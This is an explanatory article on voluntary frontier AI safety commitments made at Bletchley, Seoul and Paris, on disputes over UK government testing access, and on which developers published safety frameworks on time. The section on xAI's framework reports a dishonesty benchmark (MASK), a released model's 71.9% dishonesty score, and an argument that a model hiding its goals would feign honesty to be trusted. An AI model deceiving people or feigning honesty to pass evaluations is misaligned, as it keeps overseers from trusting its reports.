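# What happens when frontier AI developers break their AI summit commitments

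## What the developers promised at Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen AI developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. The commitments are voluntary and have no legal force. The companies promised to publish policies on the most severe risks of their models, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not bring below a limit. Some have since missed the deadline for publishing a policy or rewritten the one they had, and others have released models before publishing reports on them. Whether any of this broke the commitments depends on the wording, which is firmer in some places than critics assume and much looser in others.

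Seoul was the second in a series of international AI summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where all 28 governments present signed a non-binding declaration. Several developers also agreed there to let a British institute test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Britain and South Korea hosted Seoul together, France held the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. By the Paris summit, the focus had shifted, and speakers talked more about the benefits of AI than its dangers, according to Wilhelm (2025), in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. In New Delhi, developers signed two new voluntary commitments, to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models better in under-represented languages (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact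 Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, found no overt mention in these commitments of the earlier summits' work on risk.

### Four terms

The Seoul commitments cover only frontier AI, which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. That threshold rises as the leading models improve, so a company whose newest model trails them could argue that it has no frontier model and that the commitments don't apply to it. No one is responsible for deciding whether such an argument is right.

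A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. It sets out risk thresholds and what the developer will do when a model reaches one. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, dates the first framework to September 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. All three predate the summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI regulation, explains that the Seoul commitments drew on them. The best-known developers had therefore already largely met the main Seoul commitment, which was to have a safety framework.

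A model card, which some developers call a system card, is a document that a developer publishes with a particular model to report its capabilities, limits and safety tests. Unlike the framework, which is company policy, the card covers only that model. The Seoul text does not use the phrase "model card".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models and researches ways to reduce their risks. It describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. It was originally called the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that the new name, which he had announced on 14 February 2025, better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks. In July 2026 the prime minister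 decided to move AISI to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). Pre-deployment access means that a developer lets AISI or another outside tester use a model before the public can.

### Who signed

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the original sixteen companies. Four more joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has listed them since 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) identified them the same day. The Paris summit, the deadline for publishing a framework, opened three days later.

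| Home government | Signed in May 2024 | On the list from February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

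In the Seoul text, a company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. The text reserves few roles for governments, and most of them go to the home government. The summit host (the government that convenes a summit and announces its commitments) gets none in that capacity. Britain did more than any other country to bring about the commitments, but it is the home government of none of the twenty companies, unless Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is counted separately from its American parent. The United States is the home government of eleven.

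The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a separate document, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. It is an agreement among governments about cooperation, and it did not make the companies' promises obligatory.

### The text, clause by clause

The companies' text opens with a preamble, and the preamble contains the one promise with a deadline. Signatories undertook to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly and to demonstrate this by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the full text, then gives eight numbered commitments. In shortened form:

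- (I) Signatories will assess the risks of a model over its whole life. They will always do so before deployment, and "as appropriate" before and during training. They should take account of evaluations by outsiders, again "as appropriate".
- (II) They will set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and will monitor how close a model is to crossing them. Trusted outsiders should have a say in the thresholds, including home governments "as appropriate". The company should explain how it chose them and give specific examples.
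- (III) They will describe how they mean to keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or by guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.
- (IV) They will set out what they intend to do if a model reaches a threshold, and will go ahead only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
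- (V) They will keep investing in their ability to do all of the above.
- (VI) They will adhere to I–V, and will assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to do so.
- (VII) They will be open with the public about how they carry out I–VI, subject to an exception for risky or commercially sensitive information. They should still share fuller detail with trusted actors such as their home governments.
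- (VIII) They will explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it.

Commitment IV attracted most of the attention. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls it a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing an emergency ahead of commercial pressure. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, summed up what the companies agreed to at the summit as "establishing thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models".

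That is a fair summary, but the company does every step itself. It picks the threshold under II, measures the model under I, and decides under IV whether the remaining risk is low enough. A developer can therefore release a risky model without breaking IV if its threshold is high enough. Thresholds set by governments would have given the clause a standard from outside the company. On the second day of the summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop proposals for shared thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but until such thresholds exist, each signatory decides how strict IV is.

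The preamble also contains an unnumbered list of current best practices that signatories "affirm their commitment to implement". Some items are very general, such as building AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges, but others are concrete. Signatories promised red-teaming, in which their own staff and outsiders deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who find and report flaws, and help users recognise AI-generated audio and video. Finally, they promised to publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses.

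This last item is the closest the Seoul text comes to requiring a model card, though it is not very close. A card normally includes the results of safety tests, but a company could satisfy the best-practice item with a page on what the model is good and bad at. To argue that the text requires test results, a reader has to combine the item with VII and claim that being open about how a company carries out its risk assessments must include saying what they found.

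### What an outsider can check

The easiest promise to check is the one to publish a framework, since it depends only on whether a document is on the company's website by the opening day in Paris. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which signatories have one, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty did. Commitment VIII is nearly as easy to check, since a reader can open the framework and look for the explanation. Much the same is true of the parts of II, III and IV that require something in writing, such as thresholds.

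It is harder to judge whether the written policy is good, or whether the company follows it. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was an early attempt to record which companies already complied with each of the eight paragraphs. It left out V and VI as "too meta to evaluate". The post also notes that such a checklist doesn't cover where the thresholds lie or whether the mitigations are sufficient, which are the most important parts of a framework and the hardest to write commitments about.

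Outsiders cannot tell from documents alone whether a company kept some of its other promises, such as assessing risks during training where appropriate or keeping a given model's risks below the threshold. To check the second, an outsider would need access to the model, probably before release, and much of the developer's own test data. The Seoul text gives outsiders no right to either.

The promises that outsiders can verify are mostly about paperwork, and they have to take the company's word on the one that would actually prevent a disaster. A missing framework is therefore more likely to become public than a misjudged threshold. Anyone can check online whether a framework has been published, but a developer that quietly misjudged a threshold would look the same from outside as one that got it right.

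### The ways out

"As appropriate" occurs four times in the numbered commitments, and each time the company decides what is appropriate. In Commitment I, the phrase qualifies only assessment before and during training, so assessment before deployment is unconditional. It weakens Commitment II more, because it makes consulting the home government optional. Commitment VIII has a different qualifier, "if at all", which lets a signatory comply in full by explaining that no outsiders are involved.

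The exception in VII is wider. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". This is sensible in some ways, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous, and a company would hardly agree to publish its training methods. But the company with the commercial interest is also the one that weighs commercial harm against public benefit. Computer Weekly pointed out the limit when the commitments came out, and noted that companies should still give fuller information to trusted actors such as governments. This is a weak safeguard because the sharing has no schedule and no one can tell when it hasn't happened.

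The remaining way out of the commitments is a sentence in the preamble, and it has become the most important one. Because the science is changing, the signatories' approaches to the commitments "may evolve in the future", provided they say so publicly and give their reasons. This could mean only that a company may change its methods, such as the tests it runs, while keeping the substance of paragraphs I–VIII. But the sentence describes the approaches as those "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", so it could also mean that the paragraphs themselves may change. A company could then drop even the promise in IV by publishing an explanation.

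The difference now matters in practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. On the wide reading, a company that did this openly and gave reasons kept its word. That reading fits the grammar better, but it means the commitments require very little, and it is hard to believe that the governments thought they were announcing a promise that any signatory could cancel by publishing an explanation.

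A silent change breaks the commitments even on the wide reading. The sentence also covers only the approaches in I–VIII, so it does not excuse a late framework or a failure to report a model's capabilities. Those two promises are elsewhere in the preamble.

### What the text leaves out

The commitments set no deadline for publishing model cards. A company that releases a model in March and describes its limitations in May has still publicly reported them, as the commitment is worded. Most people would expect the description to be published with the model, when it can still affect who uses the model and for what, but the commitments don't require this.

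There is also no body that receives reports. Commitment VII refers to home governments "or appointed body", but the text appoints none and doesn't mention AISI, the obvious candidate. Nobody is assigned to judge whether a signatory has complied, and there is no sanction for failing to comply, not even removal from the list.

The British government presented the Seoul commitments as building on several earlier ones, including the voluntary commitments that American companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on those promises and identified a key design flaw, which was that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor them or inform the public about progress. The Seoul commitments improved on this a little by including a deadline and a document that people could look for, but they also lack a monitor.

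Some of the people who welcomed the commitments acknowledged that they were incomplete. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report that accompanied the summits, said in the British government's announcement that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped the commitments would lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were sufficient and when it would push for mandatory ones, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

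The closest thing the commitments have to an enforcement mechanism is Garfinkel's hope that people will read what companies publish, and that a company that falls short will suffer damage to its reputation. But according to the Effective Altruism Forum post, people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them, and were mostly content to note which companies had one.

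### Shortfalls, breaches and what follows them

A shortfall is any gap between what a signatory promised and what it did. A breach is a shortfall in which the company failed to do what a specific clause requires. An original signatory that had published no framework when the Paris summit opened was in breach, because the deadline in the text had passed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before its model card. Most readers would call that a shortfall on a promise of openness, but calling it a breach requires assuming a deadline that the text doesn't contain.

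Reactions to a shortfall are also different from consequences. A reaction is something that people say or ask in public about the shortfall, such as an open letter, a critical article or a question in parliament. A consequence is a loss to the developer or a change in its conduct, such as a fine, a lost contract, a postponed release or a restored policy. Reactions are easy to count, but consequences are harder to establish because the complaint must have caused the company to change course. A model card that appears three weeks after an angry article might be a consequence, or it might have been due that week anyway, and usually only the company knows which.

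## The first disputed promise: government testing after Bletchley, 2023 to 2024

The first public dispute over a promise of this kind began in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, when Politico reported that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet let AISI test their unreleased models. Five months earlier, at Bletchley Park, the British government had announced that developers had agreed to such tests. It is hard to say whether the three companies broke their word, because ministers described a much firmer agreement than the one in the summit document.

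### Promises before the summit

Pre-deployment access goes back to a Downing Street meeting in May 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree that his government could have their latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June he announced that they had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". That wording is loose enough for a developer to argue that "priority" access to a model already on sale would satisfy it. Officials in Downing Street did not yet know what kind of access they would get.

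In the following weeks, the government first asked for the models' weights, which the companies would not consider handing over. It dropped the request once it realised that its tests would work through a chat interface. But if AISI ran its tests on a company's own computers, the company might watch them and adjust the model to pass. The companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. AISI's testers would keep classified information out of the models. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that gives expert laboratory advice on the harmless virus could probably do the same for the dangerous one.

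In July 2023 the White House obtained a broader set of promises, which it published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed up first. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. The first of the eight commitments was to red-team models internally and externally. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, quotes a summary that put this testing "before their release". The external testers could be contractors. The companies also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments, but they did not promise to let any government run its own tests. The best-practice list in the Seoul preamble repeats most of the White House commitments.

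In July 2023, the commitments on particular models covered only those more powerful than anything yet released. A company behind the leader could therefore have released one model after another without having committed to red-team any of them. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compared new models with the company's own best model, and the companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

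*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all sixteen companies on thirty indicators, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good security reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, so the scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct.

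The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before Bletchley. On 27 October 2023, five days before the summit opened, it announced that they had done so and published its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, includes both among the summit's preparations. Outsiders could now compare a company's conduct with its published policies.

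### What the Bletchley statement contains

The Bletchley text on testing is an unsigned chair's statement from a session on 2 November 2023, the summit's second day. The participants were the leaders of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) and of the European Union, together with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Official accounts count nine companies because they treat Google and Google DeepMind as one. China had signed the declaration on the first day but did not take part in this session, which Britain had always planned for "like-minded" countries.

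According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), these participants recognised the importance of governments and AI developers in their countries working together to test the next generation of AI models. Governments also recognised their growing role in seeing that frontier models developed in their countries are externally evaluated. Such tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed".

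The statement does not commit any company to giving anyone access to an unreleased model. The developers accept a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing", which refers to their own tests. The passage on external evaluations is about what governments should do, and it gives the main role to the government of the country where a company develops its models, which for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI is the United States. Britain is covered only by looser language about governments working together "as appropriate" and about each government's duty to protect its citizens. The statement also does not define the "next generation", so a developer could call a new release an update and say that it didn't count. The statement presents AISI as Britain's own contribution, with the aim of having its tests ready for the models due in 2024.

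Ministers made the agreement sound firmer than the statement did. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", a phrase with no counterpart in the statement. The UK Government (2023) called the agreement "historic" in its press release. In the same release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warmly welcomed the new institute but did not promise it access to their models. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

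Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found few details about the early access, and UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) could not establish whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. It was voluntary, although Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be necessary later, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*. He preferred to move quickly without laws.

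Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the summit as Sunak's representative, gave the fullest account a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether the developers had agreed to provide full access, he said the statement showed that they had agreed to access consistent with such testing, but the statement shows no such agreement. Clifford may have been thinking of the separate access agreements that Britain was then negotiating with three leading developers, which he described as hugely complex.

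He acknowledged, though, that the deal was non-binding and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He also explained why they might want to. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no serious competitor. With rivals in the market, every extra month of testing would delay sales of a finished product.

### The dispute of April 2024

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing, but the government would not say on which models. On 17 April Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked Michelle Donelan in the Commons whether AISI had received access to the new models, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether developers had made any changes it requested. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024) records her reply that AISI was testing models before and after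 deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement, but that their names were "highly commercially sensitive". She also said that the government expected "relevant action" where AISI found risks and was committed to holding developers to account.

Two days later, Politico ran a report headlined "Rishi Sunak struggles to implement his 'landmark' AI testing deal". It reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed pre-release testing, of its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given access to unreleased models. Donelan's answer is consistent with this, since access to one developer's model would have made it true.

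Others soon treated the report as evidence of a broken promise. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the commitments appeared to have "fallen through", and singled out Anthropic's release of Claude 3, which it called the most powerful publicly available language model. The week before the Seoul summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that AISI's approach was so far failing to provide adequate assurance that AI systems were safe.

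The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was more careful in its 28 May report. It concluded that the suggestions, if true, would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to increase public trust. It asked the government to list the models that AISI had tested before deployment, summarise the findings, and disclose whether any developer had declined to make a change. It also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons. The committee said a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley. It was right to call the agreement "reported", because the published statement contains no such agreement. The committee's account of the dispute includes no reply from the companies.

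None of the three developers breached the Bletchley statement, because it has no clause on access. Anthropic and OpenAI have a weaker defence on the promise that Sunak announced in June 2023. If by April 2024 they had given AISI no access to models before release, they had not given it "early" access, and could argue only that they had given it "priority" access. Meta had not joined that promise. But all three had let the prime minister announce in their presence that they would cooperate on testing before release, and if Politico had its facts right, they fell short of that.

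### What followed

AISI published its first results on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit, and they covered five models that were already public. In August, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before deployment. These agreements fit the Bletchley statement better than anything Britain had asked for, because both companies develop their models in the United States. TIME reported that by January 2025 AISI had tested sixteen models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So two of the three developers in Politico's report had given AISI access to a model before launch within nine months of that report. None of the three models TIME named is Meta's, but AISI may have tested others before launch.

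It isn't clear that the dispute caused the improvement. The criticism may have helped, but Britain was already negotiating access agreements in November 2023, and contracts that involve a company's most valuable secrets take time. Politico may have reported on the companies partway through a slow negotiation.

The companies also faced no visible penalty. About a month after the report, Britain announced Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI among the sixteen original signatories at Seoul, but did not make access for AISI a condition of joining. That fits what officials had concluded during the 2023 argument over weights, that keeping the developers friendly mattered more than pressing them. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary regime. AISI could have lost the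 access it already had if it had publicly accused them.

The government replied to the committee only in January 2025, after an election had brought Labour to power. The committee published the reply as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025). Work to secure access agreements with developers was continuing, according to *Governance of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, which mentions no company that had refused. The government also promised legislation to put AISI on a statutory footing. Testing was still voluntary in October 2025, when a minister told Parliament that AISI had tested more than thirty models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

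### Seoul's wording beside Bletchley's

The Seoul text is looser than the Bletchley statement on government testing. The Bletchley statement at least says that governments should ensure external tests take place before deployment, while the Seoul text lets each company decide whether outsiders test its models at all.

Seoul is much stricter than Bletchley about what developers must do themselves. Bletchley gave them a general responsibility for safety testing, and Seoul added unconditional assessment before deployment and published thresholds.

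If the Seoul commitments had already applied in April 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI could have refused to let AISI test their models and still complied, as long as their published policies explained that no government took part in the assessments. Publishing that would have been awkward, and Clark would have learned more from it than he did from Donelan. He still would not have learned which models AISI had tested, because the Seoul commitments don't require companies to list them.

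## The February 2025 deadline for safety frameworks

The only Seoul commitment with a deadline was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. By then, ten of the twenty signatories had published a framework and xAI had published a draft. Nvidia had a framework by late March. IBM and Samsung Electronics published documents that were not about severe risks, and the other six published nothing. These results come from outside groups such as METR, because no government seems to have announced them.

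### What was due

The signatories had promised a public document "focused on severe risks". *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), a paper from the month before the summit, took this to mean a full framework covering risk assessment, thresholds and mitigations. On that reading, neither a page of general principles nor a promise to write a framework later would have been enough.

Magic, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the public list only three days before the summit, and the Seoul text sets no separate deadline for companies that join late. Magic already had a policy, but it would be harsh to judge the other three on 10 February by the same standard as Zhipu.ai, which had had almost nine months. Joining late becomes a weaker excuse as time passes, though, and MiniMax and 01.ai still had no policy ten months later.

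### Who published and who did not

The table gives the position in December 2025, with the date of each company's first framework.

| Signatory | What it published | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | On time |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | On time |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | On time |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy, 2024 | On time |
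| Naver | AI Safety Framework, 2024 | On time |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | On time |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, February 2025 | On time |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, February 2025 | On time |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | On time |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | On time |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final Risk Management Framework in August 2025 | Late |
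| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, by late March 2025 | Probably late |
| IBM | Summary of its existing AI governance | Something else |
| Samsung Electronics | Safety framework for AI that runs on devices | Something else |
| 01.ai | Nothing | Missed |
| Inflection AI | Nothing | Missed |
| MiniMax | Nothing | Missed |
| Mistral AI | Nothing | Missed |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Nothing | Missed |
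| Zhipu.ai | Nothing | Missed |

Whether Nvidia met the deadline is uncertain because METR's records differ. In mid-March 2025, METR's web list showed eleven companies with frameworks and placed Nvidia among those without one. METR counted twelve in a report later that month, adding Nvidia. METR may have found Nvidia's document some time after it went online, in which case Nvidia could have been on time.

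METR listed the same twelve companies in December 2025, so none of the other eight had published a framework since late March. Any embarrassment over missing the deadline had not been enough to make them publish one.

Little appears to have changed since. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a paper for a conference in June 2026, counts eight signatories that had not kept the promise, which matches METR's six plus IBM and Samsung. All three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai) are among the eight. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Mistral a failing grade and ranked it last of the companies it assessed. The grade covers safety as a whole, so it doesn't show whether Mistral has since written a framework. For Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, METR's December list remains the best evidence.

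IBM and Samsung are harder to classify than the six. In a footnote to its March report, METR described their documents as similar to the twelve frameworks and as responses to the Seoul commitments. On its web list, however, METR wrote that IBM had summarised existing practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". The web list's standard is closer to the Seoul text, which requires a focus on severe risks. Samsung could argue that its AI runs on phones, so it has no frontier model and owed no framework, but that would leave it unclear what Samsung thought it was promising when it signed.

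### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a weak document. When METR compared the twelve frameworks in March 2025, all but Cohere's, Naver's and Nvidia's had capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would need new safeguards. Eight had conditions for halting a release. Cohere, Magic, Nvidia and xAI had none, though Magic did have conditions for halting development.

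Commitments II and IV are mainly about thresholds and conditions for halting a release, so Cohere and Nvidia seem to have published frameworks without the two most important parts. By December, METR found that xAI had conditions for halting a release and Nvidia had conditions for halting development, but it still found thresholds at only nine companies.

METR did not design its comparison to test compliance with the Seoul commitments, and a missing component doesn't prove a breach. Naver, for instance, had no capability thresholds in METR's sense, but it did have conditions for halting a release and might argue that these amount to a threshold.

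The count of twelve also depends on a generous definition of a framework. METR counted Cohere's, although it is mainly about risks to the company's business customers and covers issues such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. A stricter reader could group Cohere with IBM and Samsung, leaving eleven frameworks.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit that tracked the promise, reported on 19 February that ten of the sixteen original signatories had publicly failed to fulfil at least one part of it. The ten included xAI, Mistral and Meta, although Meta had published a framework. The group also found vague risk thresholds at every company.

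The non-profit SaferAI came to a similar view of the twelve frameworks in a later study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. SaferAI also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of every one of its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The difficulty of the science can't fully explain the low scores, since each of those better practices was already in use at some company.

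### The companies that stayed silent

Some companies that met the deadline announced it. For example, on 7 February 2025 OpenAI published an "update on voluntary commitments", in which it cited its Preparedness Framework.

None of the six companies without a published framework seems to have explained why. A company could have argued that it had no frontier model, or said publicly that it needed more time. Outsiders could then have challenged that explanation, but the companies apparently faced no worse consequences for staying silent than they would have for explaining.

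The Chinese signatories may have had less reason to publish because China was developing its own commitments. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, they promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A Chinese developer might regard these commitments as equivalent to the Seoul commitments. But they do not replace a published framework, because a promise to assess models does not specify what results would stop a release.

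Chinese developers also had a model to copy. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a risk management framework for other developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, with thresholds for cyber-attacks, biological threats and loss of control. Adapting it would have taken a signatory far less time than writing a framework from scratch. As of METR's December list, none of Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai had done so.

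### xAI's draft and its second deadline

xAI is the one company that answered the Paris deadline with a draft. The file that xAI (2025) put online is dated 10 February, the day the summit opened. It covers two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. But xAI expected to apply it only to "future models not currently in development". It therefore didn't cover any version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, that the public could already use, or any version that xAI was already building. xAI wrote that it planned to release an updated policy "within three months".

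It is debatable whether a draft met the commitment. The Seoul text does not forbid drafts, and its preamble allows for changes in companies' approaches. But signatories were supposed to show by the Paris summit that they were developing AI responsibly, and a policy that applies to no existing model is very weak evidence of that.

xAI had published nothing by 10 May, three months after 10 February. The Midas Project pointed this out on 13 May. Wiggers (2025) reported it the same day in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* and found no acknowledgement of the missed date on xAI's official channels. The Midas Project also complained that the draft did not explain how xAI would identify and carry out mitigations, though signatories had promised to do so under Commitment III. xAI had also published a second copy of the draft, dated 20 February, with the same three-month promise. Counting from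 that date moves the deadline to 20 May, which xAI also missed.

Wiggers places xAI's draft at "the AI Seoul Summit" in February, but the Seoul summit took place the previous May, and xAI published the draft for the Paris summit. Other accounts may have picked up the error from him.

In July xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Its final framework is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the draft. The complaints may have led xAI to finish the framework sooner, or it may have taken that long to write anyway.

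In the August framework, xAI concentrated on requests that carry a real risk of more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It set two numerical criteria for releasing a model:

- The model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- The model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when asked neutrally.

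Many of the other provisions are optional. xAI "may" publish its test results and "may" temporarily shut down a system if running it would make a catastrophe materially more likely. It also reserved the right to change its approach to make improvements.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the second criterion's test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, since a model hiding its own goals would generally behave honestly in order to be trusted. The post also argued that even if the test were relevant, a pass mark of 50% would be far too lenient.

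xAI then missed the lenient mark. The week after it published the framework, it announced Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. According to the post, the model card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued in the card that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields, and that the result was not a serious concern because few people would use a programming model as a general assistant. That may well be true. But xAI had made no exception in the framework for programming models or for less capable ones.

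This failure is different from being late. Under Commitment IV, signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below their threshold. If the MASK score counts as a threshold, xAI released a model over its own limit and broke both the commitment and its own framework. xAI's best defence is that Commitment IV concerns risk, which xAI judged to be low, and that the score is only one measure of that risk. But that defence would make any published number useless, because a company could ignore it whenever it was inconvenient.

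Outsiders could spot the problem only because xAI had published both the limit and the score. They could not have found a similar problem at Mistral this way, because Mistral had no framework.

xAI replaced the August framework within five months. The new version is dated 30 December 2025, and in it xAI stated that it complied with a Californian law on frontier AI. The law requires large developers to publish a framework, and it took effect two days later. So xAI had been six months late with a final version for Paris but was in time for the law. The comparison is a little unfair, since by December it had only to revise a framework it already had. A further version from xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026.

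### The deadline in Paris

France did not make the deadline part of the Paris summit. One aim of the summit series had been to give leading companies a venue to present and improve their frameworks, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* says the French programme left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks. A company without a framework could therefore attend the summit without having to explain why it had none in any official session.

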